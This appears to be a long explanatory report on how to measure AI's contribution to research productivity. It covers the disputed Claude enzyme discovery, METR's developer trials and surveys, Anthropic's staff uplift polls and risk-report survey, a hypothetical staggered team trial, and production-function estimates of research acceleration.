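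A smaller test by Chen and colleagues compared the AI with a more realistic human alternative. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet raised the model's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%. The released version, which went through the full training developed by Anthropic's staff, scored 72%. The human-led process did better even though Sonnet was optimising for this audit and Anthropic's process had other aims too. Sonnet's advantage was that its solution used only about 2,400 training examples.

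### An enzyme that others were already studying

These comparisons test people who start from scratch, but the researchers who would otherwise have made a discovery may already have spent years on the work. A dispute in biology shows how hard that existing work can be to see. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* credited Claude with a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

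Anthropic's scientists asked the agents to look for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents searched a database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and chose 20 to examine more closely. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a series of repeated DNA sequences beside an enzyme gene and a gene for an unknown protein. The company estimated that the search would take an expert weeks or months.

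Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same systems for four years. He first came across them in 2022 but had not yet published his findings, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, confirmed that he and others had known of Mestre's work for years. Mestre told CNN that the two findings were essentially the same, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

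If Mestre is right, people had already made the discovery, so the agents did not bring it forward. They may still have let the rest of the world learn of it sooner, by however long he would have taken to publish. A search of the published literature would have missed most of this earlier work. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 paper that described an enzyme of this kind in one virus and the stretch of DNA next to it, but Anthropic says it knows of no earlier publication describing the whole system. In AI development, where companies keep many of their best methods secret, it is likely to be even more common for someone else to have made the same discovery without publishing it.

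Mestre also raised the possibility that Claude had learned of the system from him. He had used Claude for years and had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes. If Claude reproduced his idea, the idea was never Claude's contribution. This differs from preemption, in which Claude finds the pattern independently and makes a real contribution that happens to duplicate human work.

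Anthropic denies that Claude was trained on user transcripts, and says its biology team had no access to them. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), the company's technical report, also reports that session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats by examining the DNA directly. Mestre doubts that agents could have found such rare systems so quickly, and notes that the agents turned to the same 2022 experiment as his team. But he accepts that coincidences happen in a field where everyone is doing similar work.

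On the public evidence, independent discovery seems more likely, since nobody has shown how Mestre's drafts could have reached the model. The session transcripts can't rule that out, because they would not show what the model had learned in training. Searching the training data for the drafts would give much better evidence, as would repeating the original search with a model whose training data predates the drafts. Such checks also matter inside an AI company whose models learn from internal documents, because an agent could present a researcher's half-finished idea as its own.

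### The probability that AI was necessary

For most contributions there is no rival team with dated notes, and an investigator has to reason from how often similar projects succeed with and without AI. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, defined the probability of necessity for this purpose. It is the probability that a project would have failed without AI, given that it used AI and succeeded. It can't be lower than

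1 − P(success without AI) / P(success with AI)

Suppose a laboratory gives its teams six weeks for each project, and 60% of projects succeed without AI and 80% with it. Out of 100 projects, 80 succeed with AI, and at most 60 of those would have succeeded without it. AI therefore made the difference in at least 20 of the 80 successes, which gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.60/0.80, or 25%.

The true value is higher if AI also causes some projects to fail that would have succeeded without it. The value can't exceed 50%, because only 40 of the 100 projects would have failed without AI.

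The bound holds only if the projects with and without AI were comparable to begin with, which random assignment would ensure. If staff use AI mainly on easy projects, which would have done well anyway, the formula overstates AI's contribution. The teams without AI must also work independently of the assisted teams. If they copy methods that the assisted teams found, their success rate rises and the formula understates AI's contribution.

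Even with perfect data, 25% is an average over different kinds of project. Suppose half of the projects are routine and succeed 90% of the time with or without AI, and the other half are hard and succeed 30% of the time without AI and 70% with it. The overall success rates are still 60% without AI and 80% with it. But the lower bound is zero for a routine project and 57% for a hard one, so an investigator who knows which kind a project was should use the figures for that kind.

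The bound also depends on the deadline. If the laboratory allowed a year instead of six weeks, the success rate without AI might rise to 76% while the rate with AI stayed at 80%, and the bound would fall from 25% to 5%. With enough time, people might solve everything the agents can, and the bound would fall to zero even if AI had produced every solution months earlier. To find out whether AI made the difference to a particular model, an investigator should therefore set the deadline at the day the company finalized that model's training recipe.

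## Experiments and surveys on AI's help to researchers

Random assignment, which medical researchers use to test drugs, can also show how much AI helps with individual tasks. An experimenter takes a long list of tasks and tosses a coin for each one to decide whether AI is allowed. The average time for the tasks done without AI is then a good estimate of how long the AI-assisted tasks would have taken without it.

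Records of ordinary work don't provide a fair comparison between tasks done with and without AI, because developers may give the easy bugs to agents and keep the hard ones. Experimenters who randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI have to fix the task list first, because AI can change what people count as a task. For example, a developer who splits one change into three pull requests looks three times as productive if productivity is measured by the number of pull requests.

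### METR's 2025 trial

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports an early test of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code in real time. All the programmers had the same task, which was to write a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) cite a 56% speed-up from this trial, but object that a basic server is unlike most software work and probably resembles a lot of the code in AI training data.

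Their own trial, for METR, used real work. Sixteen experienced developers listed bug fixes and new features for large open-source projects, to which they had contributed for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it, and only then did a simulated coin toss decide whether they could use it. The trial covered 246 tasks of about two hours each, and METR paid $150 an hour. When the toss allowed AI, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The result is the change in average time:

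change = (time with AI allowed / time with AI forbidden) − 1

A change of −50% means that tasks took half as long, which is an uplift of 2.

The tasks took the developers 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a cut of 39%, and experts in machine learning a cut of 38%.

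The forecasts also helped to correct for bad luck in the coin tosses. On the raw averages, the AI tasks took 34% longer, but the developers had expected those tasks to be slightly harder anyway, and the 19% estimate adjusts for this. The study could not be blinded because, as Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025) points out, there is no placebo for a coding assistant. Everyone therefore knew which tasks had AI, and nobody could correct for that.

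The developers could choose when to use AI, and they most likely slowed down because they often used it where it took more time than it saved. Screen recordings show that when AI was allowed, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting, checking the AI's output or doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also knew their projects extremely well, and the code was large, old and full of unwritten conventions. Becker and colleagues warn that the same tools might well have sped up people working on small or unfamiliar projects.

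Models have improved so much since early 2025 that the trial's 19% slowdown doesn't show how much AI helps now. But its evidence that counting lines of code can mislead is still relevant. With AI, the developers wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work time. They also took 19% longer, so they wrote roughly 24% more lines per hour actually worked, and a study that counted lines would have reported a gain despite the slowdown.

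The developers could predict fairly well which tasks would take longer, but they misjudged how AI affected the time. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it, so their mistake about AI wasn't due to a general inability to estimate time.

### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with better tools and more people, and published the results in February 2026. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, some from smaller and newer projects, and together they supplied more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the time spent on tasks by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The last column converts each change into an uplift, which is the time without AI divided by the time with AI.

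| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither group's data rule out that AI made no difference. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models materially speed developers up, but the intervals alone cannot establish this. METR also based its belief that developers had become faster on conversations with them and on good reasons to think that the trial missed much of AI's benefit.

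The main reason is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. A growing share refused to take part because they would have had to do a random half of their tasks without it, so the trial lost the developers who expected AI to help them most. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

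A trial that leaves out a few such tasks can miss most of the effect. Suppose a developer has eight ordinary tasks that each take 5 hours without AI and 4.5 with it, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. If she submits only the eight, the trial will find that AI cuts her time by 10%. Across all ten tasks, AI cuts her time from 80 hours to 40, or by 50%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made working without AI less attractive. It thinks the pay cut contributed to the refusals but that developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more. Some participants also failed to finish tasks that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the remaining tasks would make work without AI look faster than it was.

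These problems all bias the estimate downward, so METR considers it a likely lower bound on the true effect. METR adds that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias. It is unclear which way other problems bias the estimate. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to report how long a task had taken. Some also produced work of a different quality with AI, for example with more tests or documentation.

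The lower bound applies to the time developers save on work they would have done anyway. If the developer in the example would never have spent 20 hours on either of her two withheld tasks, AI let her finish both in a total of 4 hours but did not save her 36 hours. Some developers told METR that they now choose different tasks to suit their agents, so some of the withheld tasks are probably ones they would not have done without AI.

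### Self-reported gains

Surveys are cheaper than trials and don't require participants to give up AI. But respondents have to imagine how their work would differ without AI, a difference that a trial would measure.

METR surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and other technical workers between February and April 2026, and published the results in May. It asked separately about speed, meaning how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value, meaning how much more useful a person's work had become. The median answer for speed was 3x. Three questions about value had medians between 1.4x and 2x. One of them asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, their team would need to replace them. On one value question, the median respondent remembered a gain of 1.3x in March 2025, reported 2x in March 2026 and expected 2.5x in March 2027.

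AI can speed up work by more than it increases the work's value, because it makes some unimportant jobs much faster. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the working week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI doesn't help with anything else, the apparent speed-up is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9x. Without AI, this person would have skipped the website and lost very little.

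METR's respondents were not representative. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents gave at least two value answers of 10x or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains.

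Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains. According to LessWrong user wunan, an early Anthropic system card gave a median of 2x among heavy users and a mean above 3x, which implies that a few people gave very high answers. For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, a Slack poll of 130 people gave a typical figure of about 4x. The Indian Express reports that by the autumn, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model were reporting about 12x on average in informal polls and interviews, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the same figure as "up to" 12x, which would make it a maximum rather than an average.

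A 12-fold gain would mean that a person does a year's work in a month. According to Infobae, METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because individual gains do not translate directly into a faster company. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

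The rise from 6x to 12x may be more informative than either figure. If staff always overstate their gains by a factor of three, the true gains still doubled, from 2x to 4x. But this comparison requires the same people to answer the same question each time with the same bias, and a casual Slack poll is unlikely to meet those conditions. METR wants to repeat its own survey with the same participants, partly to compare their expectations with their later reports.

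### Why the question is so hard to answer

An engineer who reports a 4x gain from AI has to compare her actual week with an imagined week without AI. She remembers an agent fixing a bug in ten minutes, but she never fixed that bug by hand, so she has to guess how long it would have taken. She may base her guess on the worst case. She may also forget the half-hour she spent on a different agent's wrong answer, because she never thought of it as part of any task.

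AI can also make work feel quicker than it is. Some developers in the 2025 trial reported that working with AI took less effort, and people may mistake easier work for faster work. Experience doesn't necessarily correct this error, because people doing ordinary work don't find out how long the same task would have taken without AI. By the end of the trial, the developers had used AI for many hours and still believed it had saved them time.

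The question "How much faster are you with AI?" is also ambiguous. It could refer to the tasks people would have done without AI or to the tasks they do now that they have it. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff have in mind the tasks they do now. Those include the websites that are quick to build with AI, so they give a higher figure.

The developers in the trial believed that their uplift was 1.25 when it was 0.84, so they overstated it by a factor of about 1.5. Nothing suggests that the same factor applies to the surveys, which asked different people a different question about newer models, so dividing 4x by 1.5 to get about 2.7x would not be a reliable correction. METR knows of only one study, its own, that has collected survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same measure.

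Managers may be better able to answer, because they see what several people produce and have to decide whether AI tools are worth their price. METR recommends asking them, or staff who study productivity, about the value that employees add. A manager still has to imagine what the team would produce without AI, but is less likely to be swayed by a single memorable experience.

METR researcher Kwa (2026) instead inferred the gain from output. He started from Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code a day as they used to, and concluded that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. This is his own view, and he notes that others at METR disagree.

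In a standard economic formula, if coding accounts for a third of research output and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code doubles output (8^(1/3) = 2). But this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. If the average line is worth half as much, output rises by a factor of only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Becker and colleagues observed a 47% increase in lines of code on tasks that were not finished any sooner, which is a good reason to doubt that the value of a line has stayed the same.

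### The survey behind Anthropic's February risk report

Anthropic has used its employees' judgement to assess risk as well as productivity. In its February 2026 risk report, it argued, mainly from a survey of 16 staff, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. The most important survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

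METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The lowest answer that staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 1% would have given the same answers as sixteen who put it at 45%, although only the 1% estimates would be reassuring.

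The wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey's introduction described it as a main input for ruling a higher level of risk in or out. The table with the crucial question asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought this could nudge staff to understate what the model could do.

Five of the 16 participants did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify what they had meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. This follow-up could correct errors in only one direction, since Anthropic did not contact anyone who might have chosen the lowest answer after misreading the question. METR saw only summaries of the conversations but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed people hard.

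One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a "no". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any credible report that the model had automated an important field of research during months of public use. For future surveys, it recommended more participants, neutral wording, and either an option for probabilities below 1% or a blank where staff can write any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to report how long participants had used the model. These changes would take little effort and remove most of the avoidable faults, but they would not make people better at judging a model they had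 barely used.

### What task trials miss inside a laboratory

METR's trials recorded how long individual developers took to complete each task. Such a trial gives a valid comparison only if allowing AI on one task does not affect the others. Developers on unrelated open-source projects hardly affect one another, but teams in an AI laboratory share code, ideas and chips, so allowing AI on one team's task could affect another team's work.

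A trial that gives AI to half of a laboratory's teams can miss gains that spread to the other half, which statisticians call spillover. Suppose one team uses AI to write a tool that makes experiments easier to set up. Every team adopts the tool and goes from 10 experiments a month to 15. The trial compares 15 with 15 and finds no effect, although AI has raised the whole laboratory's output by half. Ideas spread even more easily than code, because a researcher who hears at lunch that a filter works can write her own version without looking at the AI's.

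Competition for chips has the opposite effect. Suppose two teams share enough computing power for 100 experiments a month and run 50 each. One team gets AI and prepares experiments so much faster that it fills the queue, running 70 while the other runs 30. In a trial comparing the two, the team with AI would appear about 2.3 times as productive, even though the laboratory still runs 100 experiments a month. Competition for reviewers' time can cause the same error if the assisted team's code takes up most of that time and everyone else has to wait.

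A fixed list of tasks also prevents AI from changing what people decide to do during a trial. With agents available, a team might drop a careful theoretical analysis and test 400 versions of a filter instead. That decision could be AI's most valuable effect or a waste of compute, but the trial can't measure it. The trial also leaves out work that agents do alone overnight, since no developer is there to record the time.

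METR has considered assigning AI to people instead of tasks, so that each participant uses it for everything or for nothing. Participants could no longer withhold particular tasks, and they could choose projects that suit their tools. But even more developers might refuse to take part if they risked losing AI altogether, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. Spillovers would also remain, because colleagues in different groups would still share code.

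### A trial across teams

A laboratory could avoid many of these problems by randomising whole teams when it introduces a new internal model. No published trial at a frontier company has done this, so the following design and its numbers are hypothetical.

1. *Compare the new model with the previous one.* Nobody has to work without AI, which removes the main cause of refusals in METR's second trial. The result is then the value of the newest model and not of AI as a whole.

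2. *Put teams that work closely together in the same group.* If the pretraining data team and the team that builds its tools share code every day, they should get the new model on the same date. Most spillovers then stay within a group. Suppose this leaves 12 groups of similar size.

3. *Draw lots for the order of access.* Three groups get the new model at once, three after two months and three after four. The last three keep the previous model for the full six months.

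| Groups | Months 1–2 | Months 3–4 | Months 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three | New | New | New |
| Second three | Previous | New | New |
| Third three | Previous | Previous | New |
| Last three | Previous | Previous | Previous |

4. *Give each group a fixed budget of computation.* The budget covers the chips that run its agents as well as those that run its experiments. A group that spends a fifth of its budget on agents has a fifth less for experiments, and no group can fill another's place in the queue.

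5. *Count improvements that the company adopts.* Staff who don't know which group a change came from test it at several model sizes and estimate its compute-equivalent gain. The company adds up the logarithms of these gains and divides the total by the computation that the group used.

6. *Compare groups within the same two months.* If new chips arrive in month three, they speed up the groups on both models, so the new model gets no credit for them.

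The staggered start makes the trial easier to accept, since most groups wait no more than four months. It also shows how the effect develops. A group may need several weeks to learn what the model is good for, so its results could look disappointing in the first two months. The groups that never switch provide a comparison for the final two months, when all the others have switched.

For example, suppose that over the same two months, equal numbers of groups on each model use 1,000 units of computation. The changes made by groups with the new model have a combined compute-equivalent gain of 1.12, compared with 1.08 for groups with the previous model. The natural logarithms are 0.113 and 0.077, so the groups with the new model produced about 1.5 times as much improvement from the same computation. Counting changes instead would give a team a higher score for splitting one improvement into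 five changes.

### What the trial would cost and how it could fail

Delaying access slows research substantially if the new model is good. The 12 groups have 36 two-month periods between them, and in 18 of those they work with the previous model. If a group produces one unit of improvement per period with the previous model and 1.5 with the new one, the company gets 45 units instead of the 54 it would have had by giving everyone the new model at once. It loses a sixth of its potential output over six months, or one month of research. A laboratory in a close race may refuse to accept that loss, even though the experiment would give it a much better basis for deciding how to divide its chips between agents and experiments.

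Even this trial may not give a clear answer. If a group using the previous model produces two adopted improvements every two months, the trial would yield about 36 improvements from groups using the previous model and 54 from groups using the new one. With numbers this small, the 95% interval for the ratio would be roughly 1.0 to 2.3, accounting for chance alone. The true interval would be wider, because some improvements are worth far more than others and groups differ in talent and luck. The trial could detect a doubling but might easily miss a gain of 20% or 30%.

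Delays in adoption add to the problem. A group may find a better training method in month two, but the company may not include it in a full run until month nine. The analysts would have to wait for the result and credit the change to the period when the group found it.

People can also undermine the design without meaning to. An engineer assigned the previous model may ask a friend to run a hard problem through the new one, or a manager may move the most promising project to a group that already has the new model. The analysts should therefore compare the groups as they were randomly assigned, regardless of which model people used, and record any borrowing or transfers. Borrowing makes the new model look less useful than it is, while moving good projects to groups that have it makes it look more useful.

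The remaining spillovers are harder to prevent. The company could forbid groups to share discoveries for six months, but that would damage the research it wants to measure. It would be better to let a group use another's filter and credit the filter to whoever found it. The borrowing group would still benefit from building on the filter, so the estimated difference would be somewhat too small.

The most serious practical difficulty is that new models arrive so quickly. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. A six-month trial of the first would end long after staff had stopped wanting to use either model being compared. The company would have to either shorten the trial, which leaves even fewer improvements to count, or keep some groups two or three models behind their colleagues.

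The results of short trials of successive models could in principle be multiplied together. If each of three new models raised output to 1.3 times its level with the previous model, the total gain would be 1.3³, or about 2.2 times. Errors would multiply too, so if each gain could be anywhere from 1.1 to 1.5 times, the total could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.4 times.

A series like this starts from whichever model the first trial used as its baseline, so it can't measure the gain over having no AI. Measuring that would require some people to work without AI. METR suggests doing this in short, intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. It has also proposed a way to get more honest survey answers. The median respondent to its survey said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR proposes asking again and then actually taking AI away from some respondents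 for a month. This would give people a reason to think harder about their answers, and the month without AI would provide a real comparison. But the comparison would exaggerate the tools' long-run value, as any sudden loss of AI would.

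## From faster researchers to faster progress

Even if AI really made every researcher at Anthropic four times as productive, as staff reported in one poll, the company's models would probably not improve four times as fast. Experiments would need as many chips as before, and part of the progress comes from larger training runs, whose size depends on the company's budget rather than how fast its staff work.

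### Amdahl's law

Much of the gain from a fast agent disappears if the agent helps with only part of the work. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described this limit for computer programs, and the same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, including 40 hours of coding, and an agent makes the coding ten times as fast. The coding now takes 4 hours and everything else still takes 60, so the project takes 64 hours. The whole is 100/64, or about 1.6 times as fast. If the agent speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole speeds up by

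1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Even if the coding took no time at all, the project would take 60 hours, so the gain can't exceed 1.67. An agent that codes a thousand times as fast as a person is barely more useful here than one that codes ten times as fast.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a clear example of Amdahl's law at Anthropic. According to the company, Claude produces code so quickly that human review has become the constraint. Anthropic now has a Claude model read proposed changes before they are merged. A retrospective test found that this review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service, so it can reduce human reviewers' work but can't yet replace them.

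Amdahl's formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. A researcher who can now code faster can switch to projects that need more code and less of everything else, and may then speed up by more than a factor of 1.6. The extra gain depends on how close those projects are in value to the ones she gave up.

### Computation as a second input

Even if AI sped up everything that researchers do, they would still need chips to test their ideas. Economists handle such cases with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. The most common one is the Cobb–Douglas function:

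rate of progress = L^a × K^(1−a)

L is research labour and K is the computation available for experiments, both as multiples of their starting levels. The exponent a is roughly the percentage by which progress speeds up when labour grows by 1%. If a is 0.4 and labour quadruples while computation stays the same, progress is 4^0.4, or about 1.7, times as fast. Doubling the rate of progress would take about 5.7 times the labour.

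This function has no ceiling. With a million times the labour and the same chips, progress would be about 250 times as fast, which is hard to believe of a laboratory whose researchers would have almost no computation each. The CES function, named for its constant elasticity of substitution, is more general:

rate of progress = [a × L^ρ + (1−a) × K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, labour and computation are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of computation. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits how much the other can contribute. At exactly 1, the function becomes Cobb–Douglas. The table shows the rate of progress when labour grows, computation stays fixed and a is 0.4.

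| Elasticity σ | Labour × 4 | Labour × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 21 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, with labour as the 40% that speeds up. Depending on the elasticity, the result can range from a modest acceleration to a doubling for a fourfold gain in labour, or to a transformation for a hundredfold gain. Forecasts about fully automated laboratories therefore depend on the elasticity far more than estimates of AI's effect today do.

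### Whether researchers can replace chips

Researchers can save computation by thinking harder. Forethought suggests that abundant AI labour could find the bugs in an experiment before it runs, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and extrapolate from smaller models. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. Researchers can also do work that needs few chips, such as improving prompts or the software around a finished model.

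But researchers have had more chips every year, and Forethought acknowledges that this may be why they kept finding improvements. Each new scale of training may have offered easy discoveries that nobody could look for before. A laboratory with many more researchers but the same chips would not have this source of easy discoveries.

The best-known attempt to measure the elasticity produced two contradictory answers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for various years between 2014 and 2024 to examine how research computation per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. If computation and researchers are good substitutes, a company should respond to cheaper chips by buying so many more that their share of its spending rises. Whitfill and Wu found this pattern and estimated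 an elasticity of 2.58.

They then measured computation by the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, rather than by its raw amount, because useful experiments may have to grow as frontier models do. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, because models grew faster than chips became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that researchers could not replace them. The estimated elasticity of substitution was now −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

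Neither number deserves much weight. Allowing for the size of frontier models completely changed the estimate based on raw computation, which should not have happened if raw computation were the right measure. The other estimate relies on worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computation at every company. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the data can hardly show what happens when it does. There were also only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

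Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They would prefer an experiment that randomly assigns teams different amounts of labour and computation, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to keep costs down. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computation, and with both. If either increase alone would achieve little but the two together would double progress, the inputs are strong complements. Theorists have to assume an answer or leave the question out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI takes over research tasks but leaves out the limit on experiments, which it acknowledges could hold back progress.

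### From eight times as much code to twice the research

Chips limit what a laboratory gets from its labour, but the size of the labour gain is also uncertain. Kwa used Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code to estimate the serial researcher uplift, which is 2 if AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything twice as fast.

Kwa began by assuming that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helps with nothing else, and that a line of code has kept its value. With a Cobb–Douglas function for coding and other work, the uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83. It would be 2 if coding took a third of their time. He chose half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable.

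He then let the elasticity vary. This elasticity is between coding and a researcher's other work, not between people and chips.

| Elasticity | Speed-up in coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects nearly cancel out. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time on it, so they must have become far faster at coding to produce eight times as much, which frees many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time on it, and a smaller gain in speed explains the same output. This is partly luck, because the effects cancel best when code output has grown about 7.4-fold. Code and other work cannot be perfect complements under these assumptions,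 because code output could then have at most doubled.

AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. When Kwa allowed for this, the estimated uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. His central estimate is about 2.5.

The calculation is much more sensitive to what the new code is worth. AI may write more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. Adjusting for a rough middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and Kwa's estimate to about 2. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains more than a factor of two. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times in the second quarter of 2026, and AI was already writing most of it at the start.

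Researchers also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Some researchers may also be writing more code because it has become fun. Kwa's formula assumes that researchers divide their time to make the most progress, so it would count some of this code as research output.

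Nate Rush, a colleague at METR who worked on the 2025 trial, finds a twofold uplift plausible but objects to relying so heavily on one measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has only about 2.5 times as much useful code. Kwa's basic formula would then give an uplift of 1.6. Rush also questions which employees the figure covers, because it averages over everyone who contributed code in the past year.

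Rush's objection is stronger because the published figures don't show how valuable the extra code is. Anthropic could narrow the range considerably by measuring how much time researchers spend coding and by having experienced staff grade a random sample of old and new code.

### What a true fourfold gain would mean

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt takes the figure from the poll about Claude Mythos Preview literally and works out what would follow. He counts the gain as fourfold only if Anthropic is as well off with its AI as it would be with no AI and staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Such a speedup would be worth more than quadrupling the number of staff. It is also a stronger claim than saying that staff would need four times as long to do their current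 tasks without AI, since they would skip many of those tasks if they had to do them by hand.

Greenblatt uses a Cobb–Douglas function with an exponent of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for experiment computation. Quadrupling labour then makes research on better methods about 2.15 times as fast. He attributes two-thirds of AI progress to better methods and the rest to larger training runs, which faster researchers leave unchanged. Overall progress would be

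2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

times as fast, which is close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as dramatic acceleration. Greenblatt would then expect AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of 4. Most of that change would come from learning that AI was already further along than he had thought, and only a little from the faster progress.

He thinks a true fourfold gain is very unlikely. His rough guess is a 1.55-fold gain, which in his formula speeds up overall progress by about 18%. That is close to the 15–20% that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave in a podcast interview in February 2026, before Mythos Preview. Kwa's figure of 2.5 would give about 44%. The exponents are also uncertain. Greenblatt considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labour, and a fourfold gain would make overall progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast over that range.

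Anthropic agreed that progress had not doubled, but it claimed that doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or 40 if the observed uplift is 4. By Greenblatt's formula, it would take only about 5.3, and Cotra's range of four to nine is similar. For the figure to be 40, the exponent for labour would have to be about 0.25, which is lower than anything Greenblatt considers plausible. Perhaps Anthropic expects progress to double when its poll gives a result of 40, whatever the poll measures. Greenblatt wants the company to publish its reasoning or show it to outside reviewers, because a safety threshold means little if nobody knows how the company converts uplift into progress.

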